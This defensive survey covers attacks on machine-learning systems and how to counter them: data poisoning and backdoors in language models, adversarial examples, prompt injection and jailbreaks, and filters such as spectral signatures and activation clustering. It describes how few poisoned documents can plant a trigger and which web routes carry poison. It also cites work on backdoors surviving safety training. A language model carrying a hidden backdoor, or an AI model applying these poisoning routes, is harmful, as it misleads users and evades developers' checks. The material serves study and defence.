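# Defending AI systems through their data and their models: data cleaning, augmentation and encryption

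## How models are trained and attacked, and where defences go

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of how to defend against them. Its early targets, in the 2000s, were spam filters and programs that recognise computer worms. The field now also covers image classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots. Unlike ordinary computer intrusion, the attacks exploit the way a model learns from examples, although someone who wants to steal a model may well use ordinary intrusion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary.

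A defence can act on the data or on the model. Data defences check the training examples, clean them or add to them. Model defences change how the model is trained, or encrypt the finished model so that only someone with the key can read it.

### From collected data to a model in use

Suppose a company wants software that sorts job applications. It will probably start with a language model that a developer has already trained on a very large body of text, much of it gathered from the web. This long first stage of training is called pretraining. The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it for a shorter time on a few thousand past applications, each labelled with a recruiter's verdict. The resulting model is a file that the company stores and copies to a server. Recruiters send applications to the server and get back scores.

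The file holds the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that together determine what the model outputs for any input. Training sets them. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the error grows. In pretraining the right answer is usually just the next word of the text; in the company's fine-tuning it is the recruiter's verdict. The program then works out the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program goes on to the next examples. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is

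w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

*Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) explains how attackers use the same gradient calculation as training. Training takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker who has the finished model can instead take the gradient with respect to the input to learn which changes to the input would increase the error.

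### What an attacker can do, and what it takes

An attacker can interfere with a model before training starts by placing examples in the training data to change what the model learns. This is called data poisoning. Anyone whose web page ends up in the developer's collection has put an example into pretraining, and a few hundred planted documents can be enough to affect even a large model. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, or wrong about a few chosen cases. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model behaves normally unless a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. To create one, the attacker plants examples that pair the trigger with an output the attacker chooses. In the job-sorting model, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a footer that earns any application the top score.

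Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to present it. This is not much of an obstacle when a model learns from the public and then serves the public. They also describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot change the labels. The poisoned examples get their labels from the usual source but still do harm, so a check that looks only for wrong labels will miss them.

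Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list three: hostile conversations on Twitter with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours; mass emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new input after release. Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires control over the training process. That applies more to a company with its own closed dataset than to pretraining on the open web, where, they note, attackers can manipulate the source material.

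The company in the example also faces a risk because it did not pretrain the model itself. The supplier could have altered the weights directly or inserted something malicious into the training code. Tampering with the weights is called model poisoning in the taxonomy, and fine-tuning on clean applications does not by itself undo it.

Once a model is in use, an attacker can alter its inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model makes a mistake. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro give the usual definition as a search problem: for a classifier C and an input x, find the smallest change δ such that C(x + δ) differs from C(x), while x + δ remains a valid input. Looking for the smallest change makes sense for photographs, because a small enough change is invisible, but it makes less sense elsewhere. Malware altered to evade a detector must still run, a sticker on a road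 sign can be as visible as the attacker likes, and a doctored job application only has to read like an application. Many defences come with a guarantee of protection against changes up to a stated size, which is of little use where size doesn't limit the attacker.

Language models are vulnerable to two attacks related to adversarial examples. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's safety training. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read for someone else.

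The remaining kind of attack is theft. An intruder can copy the model's weights from a disk or server without knowing anything about machine learning. Someone without access to the weights can send the model many inputs, collect its answers and train an imitation on them.

Attackers differ in what they can access and what they know. They may have access to the training data, its labels, the model's weights, its source code, its inputs at the time of use, or a channel for sending queries. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. A job applicant attacking a company's model is a black-box attacker, but one who has worked out which public model the company fine-tuned, and has downloaded a copy, is a grey-box attacker and much more dangerous. Researchers often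 test against white-box attackers to find the worst case, even though few real attackers know so much.

### Where the defences go, and what each one protects

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts poisoning defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, a filter removes suspicious examples. During training, the developer can favour examples that look reliable, or limit the effect of the rest. After training, someone with access to the weights and a small set of trusted examples can look for signs of a backdoor, pick out inputs that carry a trigger, or train the bad behaviour away. A customer who only rents access to a model over the internet cannot use this last group of defences, because they do not have the weights.

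Defences against adversarial examples also belong mostly to training. Data augmentation adds altered or generated examples so that the model learns to handle variation, and adversarial training adds examples with the worst alterations the developer can find. Encryption applies later, once there is a file to protect. It can keep the weights unreadable in storage (at rest), while they travel over a network (in transit), or while a processor computes with them (in use).

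These methods serve different aims, and people often assume that one method does what only another can. Integrity of what is learned means that nobody has planted anything in the data or the weights. Robustness means that the finished model still gives the right output when someone has tampered with the input. Secrecy means that nobody unauthorised can read the weights. The standard vocabulary does little to separate these aims, since the NIST taxonomy puts both poisoning and adversarial examples under "integrity violation" and model extraction under "privacy".

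A defence against one kind of attack may not protect against another. Encrypting a model does not remove a backdoor in it. A model trained on clean data will still misread adversarial examples, because these attacks don't depend on tampering with the training set. A thief can copy even a very robust classifier from an unencrypted disk as easily as any other file. Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the resulting model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because its purpose is to protect the training data, not the model.

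Encryption mainly keeps data and models secret. The digital signatures that usually accompany it also let the company check that nobody has edited a file since it was signed, although they can't reveal problems introduced earlier. Secrecy makes adversarial examples harder to build, because attackers lose white-box access to the model. However, they can still mount black-box attacks by sending queries, which a model that serves the public has to accept.

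### How to measure a defence

Suppose an image classifier gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary test images right, so its clean accuracy is 95%. Someone then alters the images with a stated attack method, within a stated limit on how much each image may change, and the classifier still gets 600 of those 950 right. Its robust accuracy is 60%, or 600 of the original 1,000, and this figure applies only to that attack and that limit.

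The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In this example, if any mistake counts as a success, the attack succeeded on 350 of the 950 images that the classifier originally had right, or 37%. Counting all 1,000 images would give 40%, because that includes the 50 it already had wrong, so readers need to know which images a reported rate covers. For a backdoor, the attempts are inputs that carry the trigger. A successful backdoor can have an attack success rate near 100% while the model's clean accuracy looks excellent, so ordinary testing will not find it.

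A filter needs two other numbers. Recall is the share of bad examples that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of good examples that it wrongly removes. Take an invented training set of 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned:

| | Removed by the filter | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good examples | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

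Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. More than nine in ten of the examples that the filter removed were still harmless, because harmless examples are so much more common. Losing them matters if those 999 include most of what the model could have learned about some rare subject. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because this filter is right about 99.0% of the examples, while one that removed nothing would be right about 99.9%. The filter missed ten harmful examples, so 90% recall is enough if the attacker needed fifty, but not if the attacker needed only five.

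Defences usually have drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a system tuned for robustness may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they recommend measuring such properties together for any new defence. They also complain that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions and methods.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

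All of these numbers depend on the attacker. A filter that catches 90% of last year's poison may catch none of the poison designed to evade it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Much of the field's history consists of defences that did well until someone tested them against an adaptive attack.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the main cases in which defences for image models were broken. Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which spoiled the gradient an attacker would follow but did not correct the model's mistakes. They got round all seven. Tramèr and colleagues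 later broke thirteen more. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, notes that those thirteen had already been through adaptive evaluation, which was evidently too weak to expose their flaws.

Research on language models has been slow to adopt adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence being tested. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, reports that most studies of defences for AI agents still use static tests, meaning a fixed set of attacks that takes no account of the defence. Such tests can greatly overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rate passed 90% for most of them, although the original studies had reported rates near zero for the majority.

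Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails their test might still stop a casual attacker, which is useful in some settings. They would reply that a defence that can be broken in a few days on rented processors is far weaker than a cipher that no computer now available can break. Good encryption comes with a proof that breaking it is infeasible under stated assumptions, whereas most defences in machine learning have only been tested against the attacks people have tried so far. The exceptions are defences that carry a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction.

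Whoever proposes a defence should also make a serious attempt to break it, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend. They concede that this is difficult and slow, which partly explains why so many published evaluations are weak.

### The same aims in law: Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, turns these aims into duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. The article's fifth paragraph calls, where appropriate, for measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial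 examples and confidentiality attacks, which covers integrity, robustness and secrecy.

The legal terms do not quite match the technical ones. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness against attackers from "natural" robustness, which often concerns ordinary shifts in the data a model receives. Article 15 of the Act uses "robustness" for errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It sets no minimum for any of the measures above and does not specify which attacks to test against. Harmonised standards should supply these details, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

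Partly for that reason, Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

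## Controlling what enters the training set

A developer who wants to keep poison out of the training data needs to know how little of it does harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the success of a backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, and that a small number is enough. Early research on poisoned pretraining measured poison as a percentage, and usually assumed an attacker who controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models seemed safer under that assumption, because they train on so much text that few attackers could supply 0.1% of it.

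### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained bigger models on more text, typically about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set to teach the model to write normally until it met a trigger phrase, and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first.

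The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as large, and the backdoor worked about equally well.

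A filter needs very high recall to keep a large poisoning attack down to a few hundred documents. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, it must catch more than 97.5% of them to let through fewer than 250, and at least 99% to let through no more than 100.

Collecting more clean text does not make the defender's task easier, although governments have recommended it. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, advises developers to add clean examples until they "outnumber" a small number of poisoned ones. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that twenty times as much clean text made no real difference to a backdoor. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that defenders should stop relying on dataset size.

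The figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned examples. Attacks during fine-tuning can need fewer. When the same researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German on a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80%, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Training on clean data after the poisoned data does weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on backdoors other than those in the 72 models. They planted the switch-to-German backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. How fast a backdoor faded also depended on how the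 poisoned data had been mixed into training, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples. Briefly training Pythia on German questions with English answers also nearly eliminated its German-switching backdoor, but a developer must guess the behaviour before training against it this way. Nobody has yet given the 72 models the full training that commercial developers do after pretraining, so it is unclear how many documents an attacker would need for a backdoor to last into a finished product.

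### What an ordinary web pipeline removes

Poisoned text has to get into the training set to affect a model. Developers already run web pages through a series of automatic steps to filter out junk, and in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much poison these steps remove. They considered an attacker who leaves comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in archived copies of pages, then ran the copies through the published tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

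The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many open training sets take nearly all their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 of its pages and found comment sections on 3.4%.

Text extraction then removes menus, layout code and other clutter, but 71.9% of the inserted comments remained. The researchers found no advertisers' text in more than a million advertising slots, because most adverts load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. Skipping those scripts unintentionally blocks one way of poisoning the data.

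The remaining steps decide whether to keep the whole page. Rule-based filters drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps a page only if a classifier gives it at least a 65% chance of being English and it contains a couple of very common English words. A quality classifier, trained to recognise good writing, then scores the page against a threshold for its topic. Deduplication removes copies of documents already in the set, but it made no difference here, probably because two pages with different articles are not copies even if the same comment appears on both.

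| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three page filters together let through 5.5%, so the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set is

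0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% (0.15% in the paper's introduction) is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison favors the attacker because it assumes a poisoned comment on every page that has a comment section, and because it measures the first share against pages crawled and the second against documents kept. In their breakdown of comment platforms, fewer than a quarter of the pages accepted comments from people without an account.

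The filters hardly distinguish poisoned comments from ordinary ones. They removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments that reached them, but also 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they reject most pages of this kind whatever the comments contain. About one poisoned comment in 25 gets through both extraction and filtering. That makes an attack more laborious, but Graf and colleagues think automated posting could still deliver the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

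More encouragingly, the survival rate did not rise significantly when the researchers had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. But this was a fairly weak adaptive attack, tested on a single pipeline. The large AI companies keep their pipelines private, and these may be stricter or looser.

Developers could make some simple improvements. They could leave comments out when extracting text, though this would lose useful discussion, or filter comments separately and more strictly. Comparing two crawls of the same page would show what visitors had added in between. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and moderating posts. Developers can also add statistical detectors or language-model judges that look specifically for poison, or filter out whole subjects.

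### What rewriting and fine-tuning leave behind

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training, to get cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how paraphrasing affects poisoned data by having GPT-4o mini rewrite pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed almost all text that looked odd. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. In documents meant to plant a jailbreak, the trigger survived in only 6.7%, but the harmful content beside it survived in 70%. Fluent false claims that one company's products were better than a rival's also survived in 65.3% of documents. This is expected, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against backdoors that depend on a strange string of characters, including the kind in the 72 models, but a poor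 one against propaganda.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on propaganda of this sort to see how much of it lasted. Their models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the poisoned text favoured one brand over another, for example Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model, the rate was 52.5% after clean pretraining, 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and 71.5% when 0.1% were poisoned.

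Ordinary fine-tuning on unpoisoned chat and safety examples removed most of the effect. At the 0.1% dose, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand fell from 19 percentage points above a clean model's to 2.6 points above. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models lose the effects of poisoned data more easily. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. The researchers inserted those backdoors after pretraining and gave them triggers, whereas the brand preference had no trigger, so ordinary chat training could act on it directly. Clean fine-tuning examples may never contain a backdoor's trigger, in which case they don't correct the planted response. Graf and colleagues'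 models are also all tiny by current standards.

### Snapshots, hashes and signatures

Developers can also control where the data comes from and make sure nobody changes it afterwards. Records of where data came from and what has happened to it are called provenance. The NSA guidance recommends using authoritative sources where possible and keeping a signed log of every change. People can add entries to this log but can't remove them. The log doesn't keep poisoned data out, but if a source later turns out to be bad, it lets the developer find which examples came from that source and which models were trained on them.

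Most of these controls rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard hash function, gives the word "hello" a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" one that begins 185f8db3. Changing a single letter changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

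Suppose the company with the job-sorting model buys 10,000 labelled applications from a supplier, who publishes the file's hash. The company hashes its own copy and gets the same string, which shows that nobody altered the file after the supplier hashed it. But the check can't show whether the data was good before then. If one of the supplier's contractors had slipped in 60 poisoned applications the week before, the supplier would have hashed the poisoned file, and the company's check would still have succeeded.

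A digital signature also identifies who vouched for the file. An intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it, but cannot forge the supplier's signature without the supplier's private key. The NSA guidance suggests that buyers also ask for a formal statement that the data contains nothing known to be compromised, though that statement is only as reliable as the supplier's checks.

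Hashes are most useful when data can change between approval and download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that some well-known datasets were vulnerable to such changes. LAION-400M and COYO-700M contain links to images, not the images themselves. Some of the links pointed to domains that had since expired, so anyone who bought one of those domains could decide what later downloaders received from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

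The remedy is to record a hash of each image when the list is made and to discard any download that doesn't match. This works, but it also discards images that a website has only resized or recompressed. Storing a fixed snapshot of the images avoids the problem, if the curator has the space and the legal right to keep copies.

Snapshots are vulnerable when their timing is predictable. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month, and many developers train on those rather than the live site. A malicious edit made just before a page is copied can end up in the snapshot even if volunteers remove it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could affect as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The NSA guidance recommends copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them before release. Both measures make the attacker keep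 a bad edit in place for longer, but they depend on reviewers who can recognise it.

Freshly crawled web pages are the hardest data to check because there is no earlier approved version to compare them with, and a legitimate page may change completely from one month to the next. The guidance suggests looking for agreement across sites, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would lose whatever appears on only one, which is much of the web's value as training data. The guidance calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now.

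### Organised poisoning in 2026

In 2026, groups opposed to AI began openly trying to poison crawled data. The best known effort, Poison Fountain, launched around the start of the year. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers want to damage machine intelligence, which they regard as a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to serve AI crawlers a stream of faulty code and text.

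*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 responses collected from Poison Fountain. In a sample of 322 checked by hand, 68% contained real defects, such as broken logic or invented facts. The researchers then ran the code through the published filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Most of the code passed because it looks like code, which is what the filters check. StarCoder2 was trained on code repositories, not web pages, so the test shows what would happen if someone uploaded the faulty code to a repository.

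Very little of the material seems to have reached the public archives. In Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed and another 550 from two "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a widely used training set. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may hold more.

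Fourteen documents are very unlikely to matter, especially as Poison Fountain aims at general damage and not at a backdoor. General damage does depend on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained small language models with varying shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity Δ roughly followed

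Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results, which varied with the size of the model and the length of training. Under this rule the damage shrinks towards nothing as the share does, so the sheer size of a dataset gives some protection against vandalism that it doesn't give against backdoors. No study has yet shown that Poison Fountain made any deployed model worse.

The most visible success of such groups had little to do with training. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summaries falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traced the claim partly to a Reddit group that posts misinformation for AI models to pick up, and partly to the AI's poor handling of its sources. By August the group had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’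 AI systems* (2026). AI search tools summarise pages they retrieve when someone asks a question, so even a model trained on clean data could have made the same mistake.

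## Finding poisoned examples before training

Ordinary web filters are poor at separating poison from clean data because they are built to remove junk, and most poison isn't junk. Zhang and colleagues compared the poison from three published attacks with clean versions of the same data and found that ordinary filters passed the two at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. Developers who want to catch poison need filters designed to detect it. Most such filters are based on the idea that poison must differ from clean data in some way to change what the model learns, so they remove unusual examples.

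### Anomaly filters

An anomaly filter scores each training example by how unusual it looks and discards those with the highest scores, such as the top 5% of each class. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of these filters, which differ only in how they compute the score.

The simplest score is an example's distance from the centre of its class. Suppose x is a list of numbers describing an email, such as how often each word appears in it. The centre μ_y is the average of these lists over all emails labelled y, and the score is the length of x − μ_y. A variant measures the distance only along the line joining the two class centres, because differences in other directions help less in telling the classes apart.

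A nearest-neighbour filter scores an example by its distance to, say, its fifth-closest neighbour, so an isolated example scores high even if it lies near a centre. A loss filter trains a model on all the data and scores each example by its loss, which is high when the label doesn't fit what the model learned from the rest. The remaining filter finds the few directions in which the data vary most and scores each example by how much of it lies outside them.

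All five methods must estimate what is normal from data that already contains the poison. They also remove unusual but harmless examples. In the job-sorting company's data, an application from a retired lighthouse keeper would probably score high on most of them.

The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which took the filters into account. The researchers then designed attacks to evade them. With poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite all five kinds of filter.

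The new attacks worked because the poisoned examples were coordinated. An example that would look strange alone can look normal among similar ones, and it may not have a high loss once the model has trained on it. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty measurements, whereas an attacker can plan all the poison together. Their attacker had advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set, and the models were linear classifiers, which are far simpler than neural networks. The attacks also aimed to raise the overall error rather than plant a backdoor.

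### Spectral signatures

Backdoors give a filter something more specific to look for. A trigger may be a single pixel, which hardly affects the distance between two photographs, but a model that has learned the backdoor must respond to it strongly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore used a trained network's internal values to look for poisoned examples. A network processes its input in layers, and a late layer's output is the input's representation, a set of numbers that reflects the features the network has learned to use.

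Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Take the n examples that share one label and compute the representation R(x_i) of each.
3. Subtract the average representation R̂ from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction in which these representations vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².
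6. Remove the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores, where ε is the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. After doing this for every label, retrain from scratch on what remains.

The direction v tends to point towards the poison because poisoned examples all differ from the rest of their class in the same way, while photographs of birds differ from one another in many directions. When Tran and colleagues added aeroplanes carrying a trigger to the "bird" class, the largest singular value of M, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not separate the poison, because ordinary photographs vary too much.

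The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a small coloured mark as the trigger. The table gives some of their results.

| Target class and number of poisoned images | Attack success rate before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success rate after retraining | Rate for a model trained on clean data |
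|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat, 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog, 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse, 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer, 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. In the run in the first row of the table, it caught 193 of 250 poisoned images, a recall of 77%, but the 57 it missed were too few to implant the backdoor.

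The method discards a good deal of clean data because the defender doesn't know which class is poisoned. With ε set to 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so it discards at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset. The method also requires training the model twice, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

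### Why the guarantee fades when poison is rare

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must work. Let ε now stand for the poisoned share of a class, let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of its clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If the condition holds, some cutoff along v misclassifies less than a fraction ε of the clean examples and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones. With ε at 5%, recall is above 95% and the false-positive rate is below 5%.

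The condition depends on the poisoned share, ε, because mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line between their averages. The method finds the poison when this added variance is clearly larger than the ordinary variance, which can be as much as σ². Halving the poison roughly halves the added variance, and only a wider gap between the two averages can make up for it.

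For ε = 5%, the gap has to be at least

√(6/0.05) · σ = √120 · σ ≈ 11σ

The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. For that share, the gap has to be at least

√(6/0.0000016) · σ = √3,750,000 · σ ≈ 1,900σ

The second figure is only an illustration, because pretraining text has no classes and the share counts tokens, not documents. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so the method may find poison that doesn't meet it. But a defender can't count on a gap of 1,900 standard deviations. For a real dataset rather than an idealised distribution, the proof requires an even larger squared gap, 10σ²/ε, and a number of examples that grows as the poison gets rarer.

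Even where poison is common, the method's results depend heavily on its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, applied it to models that summarize computer code. They varied the number of singular vectors, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was still 100% after filtering with the usual settings, but 4.29% with the best ones. No single choice of settings was best in every scenario, and a defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

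### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same observation. A poisoned network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it relies on different features in each case, so the outputs of its last hidden layer should differ. The method collects those outputs for every example with a given label, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm.

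K-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. One clue is their relative size, since clean classes tended to split about evenly, whereas poison formed a small cluster of its own. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. A slower test is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and see how it labels the removed examples. If it classifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the original labels were probably false. The defender can also look at a sample from each cluster.

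In experiments on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, k-means put poisoned examples in a different cluster from clean ones over 99% of the time. Clustering is less effective against subtler triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it cannot separate the poison well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Clustering methods can also mistake clean examples for poisoned ones. *GradSentry* (2026) proposes a filter for language-model fine-tuning that examines the gradients each example produces. In tests on datasets with no poison, this filter kept more than 99% of the examples in three question-answering sets, while clustering methods could still force clean examples into abnormal groups.

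SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, refines spectral signatures. The original method can miss the poison if clean examples naturally vary a lot in some other direction, because v, the direction of greatest variation, then points that way. SPECTRE first estimates how the clean data vary, using statistical methods that a minority of bad examples can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean data vary equally in every direction, which makes the poison stand out.

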